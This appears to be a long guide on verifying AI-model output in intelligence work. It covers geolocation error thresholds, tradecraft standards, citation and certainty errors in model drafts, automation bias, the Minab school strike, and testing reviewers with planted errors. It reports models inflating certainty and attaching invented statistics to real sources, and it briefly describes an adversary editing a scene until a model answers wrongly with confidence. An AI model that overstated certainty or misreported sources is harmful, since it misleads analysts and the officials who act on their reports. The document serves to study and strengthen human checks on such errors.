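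Whether a model's answer needs checking depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. If confirming a location takes an hour and acting on a wrong one wastes 200 hours of work, a check that catches every error is worth doing when the model is wrong more than 0.5 per cent of the time. The threshold would be far lower if a mistake could send a train over a damaged bridge. The error rate also has to include answers that pick the wrong bridge, not just the wrong country. Even Anthropic's best model was more than a kilometre out on about 76 per cent of its photos.

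Evaluators would need a much bigger test than most of those described here to show that a model's error rate meets a 0.5 per cent threshold. To be 95 per cent confident, they would need about 600 photos with no errors, or about 950 with one. A perfect score on Bellingcat's 52 photos would only have shown that the error rate was below about 6 per cent.

A model doesn't have to meet the threshold on every photo, though. An agency could skip confirmation only when the model reports very high confidence, provided that someone had tested those answers separately and found almost none of them wrong. This requires good calibration, and the evidence suggests that calibration gets worse as the question gets more precise. Results from models that can decline to guess are somewhat encouraging. Grok 4.3 averaged 4,419 points on the locations it chose to answer, which is higher than all but two models'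 averages on the full set. But a model would get the same score if every guess were about 184 kilometres off.

The test photos would also have to resemble the ones analysts receive, including dark, blurred and cropped images. When Mao and colleagues cut each view to its top or bottom half, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98 per cent of its score and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33 per cent. The benchmarks also use genuine photos, so a low error rate on them does not protect against someone who wants to deceive an analyst and could change a street sign, then keep editing until the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

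Even a person who is less accurate than the model can improve the result. If a model that is right 95 per cent of the time suggests 1,000 locations, 950 will be correct and 50 will be wrong. Suppose an analyst compares each one with satellite imagery and accepts 90 per cent of the correct locations and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The analyst will then accept 855 correct locations and 5 wrong ones, reducing the error rate from 5 per cent among all suggestions to 0.6 per cent among accepted ones. The analyst will also reject 95 correct locations, so rejected locations should get a second look before anyone discards them.

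The improvement comes from the model and the analyst using different evidence. The model recognises a kind of place, while the analyst checks whether specific features line up in imagery that the model did not supply. The benefit shrinks if the same lookalike bridge fools both, or if the analyst trusts the model and looks less carefully. If the analyst accepts half of the wrong locations, the error rate is 2.8 per cent. Talreja and colleagues think the strongest system may be a combination of people and machines, as in face recognition, where people with exceptional ability have verified the machine's matches.

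A second analyst can also check the first analyst's comparison for mistakes by redrawing the lines through the silo and the pylon, which isn't possible with coordinates alone.

Software may eventually compare photos with reference images as well. Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool in The Paper's test, compares a photo with satellite and street-level images and produces a report with supporting pictures and an estimated margin of error. Its median error was 630 metres, slightly worse than ChatGPT's, so the extra comparison has not yet shown a clear benefit. Bellingcat is developing tools for AI agents and reports promising early results. If such tools save the reference images and the camera position, a person can check a match in minutes. A few thousand of these checks would show which kinds of image no longer need a human check.

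For some work, analysts already don't need to confirm each location a model gives. Someone sorting 10,000 photos by country can accept the model's locations and measure the error rate on a random sample. But when an assessment depends on one location, as it does with the bridge, none of the published results comes close to justifying leaving that location unconfirmed.

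## Checking a draft written with a model

A model that drafts a report can misstate a location that analysts have already confirmed. It can also turn a railway company's cautious notice into a firm statement, or omit an analyst's admission of low confidence. These drafts usually read well, so a checker can't rely on a general impression of quality alone.

### The nine tradecraft standards

US agencies judge finished reports against Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces it to a law that Congress passed after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, which ask an analyst to:

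1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments
3. distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
5. show relevance to the customer and address implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether judgments have changed since earlier reports
8. make accurate judgments
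9. use visual information where it helps

A model's draft is most likely to break standards 2 and 3, because rewriting easily changes how certain a sentence sounds and blurs the difference between what a source observed and what someone inferred. McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote the paper on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, gives an example. A surveillance team reports that a driver ran red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A summary that says the driver drove "evasively" replaces three observations with an interpretation, which could be wrong because a lost driver might have done the same things.

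Drafts also break standard 1 when they cite sources that don't support the claim, and standard 6 when they leave out significant contrary evidence, which the directive tells analysts to acknowledge. A reader can often spot a missing alternative or an irrelevant chart from the draft alone, but has to open the original to find a dropped caveat.

### Words for likelihood

Under standard 2, analysts who express likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms:

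| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A report that mixes the two sets must carry a disclaimer. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. The directive bans stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "likely, with low confidence" to mean "not very likely".

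A model that varies these terms for style can change the estimate. Replacing "unlikely" with "highly improbable", for example, moves it from 20–45 per cent to 5–20 per cent. "May" and "possible" aren't on the scale. An analyst can quote them from a source but should not use them to express the likelihood of a major judgment.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a text. They had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings, and another model compared each paraphrase with the original. Between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty. When the models rewrote the findings as news, between 44 and 75 per cent did, compared with 24 per cent of news versions written by people. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

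Some of these changes are slight, and the human annotators in the study often disagreed about which of two texts sounded more certain. Rewriting whole academic abstracts changed fewer claims, about 15 to 25 per cent, but increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. Errors can also build up over repeated rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. This is a concern for an intelligence report that has already been translated and summarised.

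Telling the model to preserve certainty helps only partly. With that instruction and two others, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the original's certainty fell from 51 to 40 per cent on average. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removed most of the bias, but individual sentences were still unreliable.

An analyst can ask a model what probability it assigns to a word such as "unlikely", but should spell out what 0 and 100 mean. In preliminary tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models sometimes read the scale backwards.

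### Checking one claim at a time

Reading a draft from top to bottom encourages the checker to follow its argument. It is safer to take the draft apart:

1. **Split it into single claims.** Each claim should be able to be true or false on its own. "Trains have stopped while engineers inspect the bridge" contains two.
2. **Mark each claim as fact, assumption or judgment.** The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. A fact needs a source. An assumption that the argument depends on needs to be stated openly, along with what follows if it is wrong. A judgment needs sound premises and the right degree of certainty.
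3. **Open the cited passage.** Model output is a secondary source, so the analyst reads the original item and enough of the text around the passage to understand it.
4. **Compare the passage with the claim.** It may support the claim, support only a weaker one, be silent, or contradict it.
5. **Correct or delete the claim.**
6. **Read the whole draft for what is missing.**

Analysts need to treat hard cases in step 4 consistently. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, has useful rules for its automated checker. A source that backs only one part of a claim counts as partial support. A source that won't open doesn't count as a contradiction, so if the railway's website is down, the analyst records the claim as unchecked. If the cited source doesn't support a claim but a second source shows it is true, the original citation still fails and the analyst has to replace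 it.

The easiest problem to miss is a source passage that supports only a weaker claim than the draft makes, because the passage is about the right subject and uses many of the same words. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions that help catch this. They cover whether a summary has dropped a word such as "may" or "suggests", turned one source's claim into a general consensus, or presented a preliminary finding as established.

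### A draft about the bridge

By the afternoon, a second analyst has confirmed the bridge's location, and the first analyst gives a model four items. The video shows a hole in the footpath, but a parapet hides the track. A notice from the railway company says services "may be affected" while engineers inspect the bridge. A local newspaper article says police have closed the road bridge downstream. The analyst's notes, written before the article appeared, say: "Assume damage extends to track. Trains probably can't cross today. Low confidence, only one video."

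The model writes:

> An explosion damaged the railway bridge on the morning of 16 April, leaving a hole in the footpath on the third span from the east bank (video). Rail traffic has been halted while engineers inspect the bridge (railway notice). The damage has weakened the track, and relief trains will be unable to cross today (analyst's notes). The road bridge downstream remains open (newspaper).

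The analyst splits this into eight claims:

| Claim | Type | What the cited item contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The footpath on the third span has a hole | Fact | The video shows it | Supports |
| The damage happened on the morning of 16 April | Fact | The post says so; the shadow fits the time but can't settle the date | Supports a weaker claim |
| An explosion caused it | Fact | The video shows no cause | Silent |
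| Rail traffic has been halted | Fact | Services "may be affected" | Supports a weaker claim |
| Engineers are inspecting the bridge | Fact | The notice says so | Supports |
| The damage has weakened the track | Assumption, written as fact | The notes only assume it | Supports a weaker claim |
| Relief trains will be unable to cross today | Judgment | "Probably", with low confidence | Supports a weaker claim |
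| The road bridge is open | Fact | Police have closed it | Contradicts |

Of the eight claims, two were supported, four were supported only in a weaker form, one had no support and one was contradicted. Six needed changing, even though every citation led to a real item on the right subject. The analyst's notes can show only what the analyst meant, so the judgment about the trains still depends on the evidence behind it.

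The analyst then looks for what the draft left out. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists three errors that agents make when they combine many sources. Agents overlook conflicting evidence or rely too much on sources they found early, fill gaps with material that no source supports, and drift from the question. Checking single claims should catch unsupported material, but to catch the other errors, the analyst has to reread the source items and the officials' question.

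The last paragraph of the newspaper article mentions that a freight train crossed the railway bridge at 11:30, after the channel had posted the video. None of the eight claims mentions this, so checking them would never have revealed it. One crossing doesn't prove that the bridge is safe, since the driver may not have known about the hole. But it is the best evidence so far about the track, and the analyst changes "probably" to "a roughly even chance". The corrected text reads:

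> A video shows a hole in the footpath on the third span from the east bank of the railway bridge. The person who posted it says the damage happened on the morning of 16 April, but we have not confirmed the date. The railway company says services may be affected while engineers inspect the bridge. A local newspaper reports that a freight train crossed at 11:30, after the video appeared. We assume that the damage extends to the track, which the video does not show. There is a roughly even chance that the damage will keep relief trains from crossing today. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one video and an untested assumption. If engineers find the track sound, trains could cross today. The newspaper also reports that police have closed the road bridge downstream.

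This version is longer and less satisfying to read, but the officials can learn from it that they should call the railway's engineers before sending a train.

### How often summaries and citations fail

The bridge draft is an invented example. Measured error rates depend heavily on the task. The largest study by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked each answer's accuracy and sourcing, and whether it separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

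EBU (2025) reports that 45 per cent of the answers from four AI assistants had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent.

These assistants are now more than a year old, and they were already improving. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the rate of significant issues on questions about BBC news fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the BBC's earlier study and this one. The assistants also had to find their own sources, which is harder than summarising four items an analyst has supplied.

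Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, are closer to what an intelligence analyst might use. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research queries and checked each citation. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. A checker who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject would therefore miss most of the faulty citations.

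Citations got worse as the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its cited claims that were supported fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages as the number of pages grows.

The scoring may exaggerate the failures, though. It compared each claim with one source at a time, so a claim that only two sources together supported could fail against each. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from that benchmark, so stricter scoring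 probably explains part of the gap.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open-source systems to find where errors begin. Each system divides the work among several agents that search, summarise, take notes and write. Of the report sentences that needed a citation, 58.7 per cent had adequate support in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

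About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, sentences that the agent's own input did not support. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, where the claim might be true but a reader could not trace it. For TrajectoryKit, the share of hallucinations was 95 per cent, and the system often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In MS-Agent, 0.9 per cent of the sampled sentences in such summaries were wrong, compared with 62 per cent for AI-Q's search agent, which summarised all the results of a search together. The two systems also used different models, which may explain part of the gap. But when the researchers gave AI-Q's report-writing agent extracts from single documents instead of combined notes, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent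 in a larger test. An analyst can do something similar by having the model summarise each item separately and keeping the extracts beside the draft.

### What automated checkers catch and miss

A second model can do much of step 4, which saves a lot of time on long drafts. The automated checker that Hirsch and colleagues used gave the same label as human annotators for 76 per cent of 50 sentences. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be from about 63 to 86 per cent. The checker had to choose among six labels, so some of its mistakes only confused one kind of error with another. Two people also disagreed fairly often before a third settled the label. Still, at 76 per cent, about ten labels would be wrong in a draft with 40 claims.

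That is good enough for deciding which claims to read first, but not for clearing a claim that an assessment depends on. The method is safer if the checker must copy out the exact passage it relies on, as Hirsch and colleagues required. Ordinary text search can then confirm that the passage exists, and a person can compare two short pieces of text instead of searching a long document. Software without a language model can also test links and check whether names, figures and quotations match the source.

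A checker that compares the draft only with its citations will miss some errors. It will not find the freight train, because the draft never mentions it, and if the post is false, it will still pass a faithful summary of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers every step from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. A checker may also make the same mistakes as the drafting model, because models often share errors.

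The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. Verified intelligence needs traceable claims, calibrated confidence and an analyst's review, and it must show where sources disagree. None of the papers covered in the review shows a language-model system fully meeting that standard.

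### Whether the standards should change

Every error in the bridge draft already violates Directive 203, but the directive does not mention AI. McMahon made an early proposal to change that in a 2024 paper. McMahon argues that analysts may struggle to separate a tool's suggestions from their own thinking, and cites studies in which office workers let a tool's judgment replace their own. The proposal would add a paragraph to the directive's section on objectivity, requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

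The proposal applies only to judgments, because software now processes so much material that analysts may not know where AI was involved. McMahon also wants a standing group to study how AI affects the standards, and an exercise in which one committee invents uses for the tools and another works out how each use could cause an intelligence failure.

In May 2026 an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argued for wider reforms. The reforms would keep the core principles but extend the rules on describing sources and methods to the data a model received, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. Agencies would build these requirements into the tools. The piece also calls for better rules for dashboards and maps, because a polished graphic can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. It warns that tradecraft can become a bureaucratic performance, which is a reason to be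 careful about adding paperwork.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst criticizes the seven-step likelihood scale for demanding precision to within five percentage points and proposes four steps instead. The scale is that precise only at its two ends, since the other bands are 10 to 25 points wide. More seriously, the former analyst says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the scale. If analysts use "likely" loosely and a model follows the official scale, the draft will look more precise than the analysts' judgments.

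There is little reason to rewrite the nine standards in Directive 203, because a dropped caveat is the same fault whether a person or a model dropped it. There is a better case for adding to them, since the directive has no instruction to form a view before reading a model's output or to record which prompt produced a paragraph. McMahon's paragraph would help with forming a view first, and The Cipher Brief's proposal would help with recording prompts.

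### Who is accountable for the wording

Analysts are accountable for the judgments they put forward, even if a model chose every word. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025) says that intelligence personnel remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI. Most of Directive 505 does not apply to free, unmodified AI tools that analysts use on the same terms as the public. But Directive 203 covers the finished report whatever tool helped to write it, so an analyst cannot avoid responsibility by using a public chatbot.

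The analyst should be able to explain, without looking at the draft, why there is a roughly even chance that relief trains can't cross, what that estimate assumes and what would change it. An analyst who can only point to the model's paragraph hasn't made the judgment yet and shouldn't send the draft.

The agency also has duties under Directive 505, which requires that personnel be able to review, challenge and reject an AI system's recommendations, and that agencies have a process for dealing with inaccurate output. An analyst who cannot open the railway notice, or who has two minutes to approve eight claims, cannot do the checking they are held accountable for. If a bad report results, the managers who set those conditions share responsibility for it.

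## Making sure the human check is a real one

An analyst who has enough time and can open every source may still check badly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors this bias causes. People follow wrong advice, as an analyst would by approving the explosion in the bridge draft, or they overlook a problem the machine did not flag, such as the freight train missing from that draft.

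Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's correct answer. Telling them to be more suspicious is therefore not enough.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task close to intelligence work. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised five times with feedback, and then judged ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained.

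Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, these figures measure how much it influenced people, not how often it misled them.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical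 model, the researchers estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the other group, but the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but they can't prove it, and the two surveys were three years apart.

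Results from studies of doctors vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, the AI's advice moved them across a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. It corrected a wrong judgment 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times (about 7 per cent of all assessments). Time pressure did not make experts abandon right judgments more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

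The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced ones, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

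Part of the difference may be that the cadets and the tumour experts committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they rated the image. The ten correct suggestions probably mattered too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. If that holds for language models, people will find the remaining errors harder to catch as the models improve.

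The effort needed to correct an error also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An older review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people skip independent checks most often when they are under mental strain. An analyst with forty items to finish before a deadline is under strain and has little time for extra work.

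Automation bias does not appear in every study, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show that they checked it.

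Intelligence analysts are also experts doing their own work, so the mammogram results may be too pessimistic for them. Published rates range from a few per cent to more than half, so an agency has to measure the rate among its own reviewers rather than assume one.

### When people overrule a model that is right

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted a rejection whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch. They had 516 cadet trials, about the number expected if they counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 ≈ 519). The total would then include cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was correct and matched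 the advice.

Other evidence still suggests that aversion is a real problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review finding that people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could use a language model and 74 per cent for those who could not, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have dismissed good answers or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

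Overruling a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

Even a conscientious reviewer needs time. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The company Palantir makes this software, which combines intelligence from many sources. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets would leave a reviewer this long for each:

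| Reviewers | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1, working without pause | 86 seconds |
| 10, each working an eight-hour shift | about 5 minutes |
| 10, working without pause | about 14 minutes |
| 20, working without pause | about 29 minutes |

The table is an illustration, because the real staffing is not public. People may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began, and more than one person normally looks at each. The figure of twenty staff comes from Kahn and colleagues, who report that a US Army corps using Maven before 2026 matched, with that many people, a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Researchers at the British defence think tank RUSI write in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the extent of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window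 in which to review intelligence.

Planners can do the same calculation in reverse before they set a pace. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. With 20 shifts available, reviewers can properly check 320 targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though other counts differ.

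Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the newspaper that a series of smaller failures led to the strike. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still classed the site as military. The officials also blamed a compressed schedule, deep cuts to teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and over-reliance on AI by some personnel. O'Connor adds that ignored warnings contributed to the strike, according to press reports citing US officials. There was at least one chance to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

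Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, the officials said, though it isn't clear why. If they took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound, they missed an error because Maven had not flagged it. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying intelligence deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The RUSI researchers also call the strike a human error, apparently due to faulty historical data. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* recounts that Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude during the war, but Claude's role in this strike, if any, is unknown.

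Most of this account comes from anonymous officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in March to share the investigation's findings, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, O'Connor reports, although officials had told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

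Checking the date of the underlying information could have caught the outdated record. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. For each site, the reviewer should ask when someone last observed what the record describes, and what the newest image shows. The date of the last database edit is not enough, since a clerk can reformat an entry without anyone looking at the site. Software can compare the dates for every target and hold back those with no recent observation, so a person only has to compare the images.

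This check could also fail. Someone with 86 seconds to do it might see the old compound in a new image because the record led them to expect it. Comparing dates doesn't show who is inside a building, and a recent observation can be wrong.

### Recording a view before seeing the model's

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. In the bridge case, the analyst would read the four items, write "roughly even chance that relief trains can't cross, because a freight train crossed after the video appeared", and save that with the time. They would open the model's draft only after that. If the draft changed their mind, they would write down which piece of evidence did it, and good writing in the draft would not count as evidence.

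This gives up some of the model's speed, so it makes sense mainly for judgments that a decision depends on. It may also encourage aversion to the model's output, since people like to keep an answer they have committed to. The note should therefore include what would change the analyst's mind, such as an engineer's report on the track.

The way software presents the model's answer also affects how well people check it. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but that they help when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. The exact passage from the railway's notice helps a reviewer more than three sentences about why the model relied on it. The software should also make correcting a claim as quick as approving it, because tired reviewers will approve claims if approval takes one click and a correction requires filling in a form.

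Another option is to have the model give no answer when its confidence is low. But *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this led them to miss problems in more cases, though it reduced the harm from bad advice. When the model gives no answer, the reviewer should check the source.

### A second reviewer who works blind

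A blind reviewer gets the officials' question and the original items, but not the model's draft or the first analyst's conclusion. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4).

Real misses are rarely independent, even between people who never speak, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy ones that each of two reviewers catches 90 per cent of the time, and half are hard ones that each catches 30 per cent of the time. Each reviewer catches 60 per cent overall, but together they miss (0.1² + 0.7²) / 2 = 25 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if their misses were independent. Choosing reviewers with different knowledge helps, because a railway engineer and a linguist will find different errors in the same report about a bridge.

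A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may add much less than one who can't. If the first reviewer misses 40 per cent of errors and the second catches only one in ten of those, the pair will still miss 36 per cent.

The two reviewers should each write down a conclusion before comparing notes. If one says that trains can probably cross and the other says they can't, the disagreement is useful in itself, and they should return to the evidence before settling on a compromise.

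### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency can measure how many errors a reviewer misses by planting some. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. At the agency, someone takes finished drafts that a team has already checked thoroughly and adds 20 mistakes of the kinds that models make, such as a dropped "may", a wrong name, a citation to a page that doesn't support the claim, or a site record eight years out of date. The reviewer knows that tests happen but not which drafts contain the planted mistakes.

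Suppose the reviewer finds 12 of the 20 planted errors and misses 8, or 40 per cent. With so few planted errors, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 61 per cent. If they had missed 80 out of 200, the estimate would still be 40 per cent, but the range would narrow to about 33 to 47 per cent. An agency can plant that many errors over several months, or pool a team's results to learn how well the whole process works.

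The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewer misses. If the same reviewer has corrected 30 real errors in a month's reports, and these are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the reports originally contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50 errors. About 20 remain, though the uncertainty in the miss rate means the number could be anywhere from 8 to 48.

The test must also include correct claims, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find all 20 errors. If the drafts contain 180 correct claims and the reviewer challenges 9, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent.

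Planted errors can make reviewers look more careful than they really are. Reviewers who find an error on every page stay alert, but their attention may lapse after fifty clean pages, so the test should space the errors far apart. The errors should also be subtle, because any reviewer would notice a bridge placed in the wrong country. Testers should not plant errors in a report that is about to go out, because any that the reviewer misses will go out with it.

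### Counting changes and rejections

Between tests, an agency can watch how often reviewers change or reject what a model produces. A reviewer who approves 500 claims in a row is either working with an excellent model or no longer checking. But the rate alone can hide a lot. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reject 40:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
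| Wrong claims rejected, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Right claims rejected, out of 950 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 20% | 90% |
| Right claims rejected | 0% | 3.7% |

The last two rows correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance as *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines them. To calculate them, someone has to recheck random samples of both the approved and the rejected claims. Reviewer B made the draft worse by removing 35 correct claims and only 5 of the 50 wrong ones.

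Managers should not turn the rejection rate into a target, because reviewers who must reject 5 per cent of claims will do so regardless of how many are wrong. Sudden changes in the rate are more informative. If it falls from 8 to 1 per cent after the agency adopts a new model, planted errors can help show whether the model has improved or the reviewers have become less careful.

Some mistakes show up only when somebody acts on the report. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. For the bridge, checking means asking the railway what its engineers found and comparing that with the analyst's estimate.

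### How much checking a decision deserves

No agency can give every paragraph a blind second review, so the amount of checking should match the harm a mistake could do. The scale below is a proposal, and each level adds to the one above it:

| What depends on the report | Who checks what |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet: a background note | The author opens the source of any claim they intend to reuse, and checks its names, dates and figures. |
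| A routine decision that is cheap to reverse | The author traces every claim to its source. A colleague compares the main judgments with the evidence. |
| A decision that is expensive or hard to reverse | The author records a view before reading the model's output. A second reviewer works blind on the judgments that matter most. |
| A decision that could cost lives | The blind reviewer comes from outside the team and works through all the evidence. A specialist checks technical points, such as the strength of the track. Just before anyone acts, a person with the authority to stop the decision confirms that the information is current and that nobody has left an objection unanswered. |

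The same sentence can need different levels of checking depending on its use. "The bridge has damage to its footpath" needs little checking in a study of the region's railways, but a great deal when officials are about to send a train across. If a reader wants to base a decision on a background note, someone has to check it again at the higher level first, and should do so early. In spring 2026, aircraft were already in the air to intercept a Chinese ship when US officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which cites CNN.

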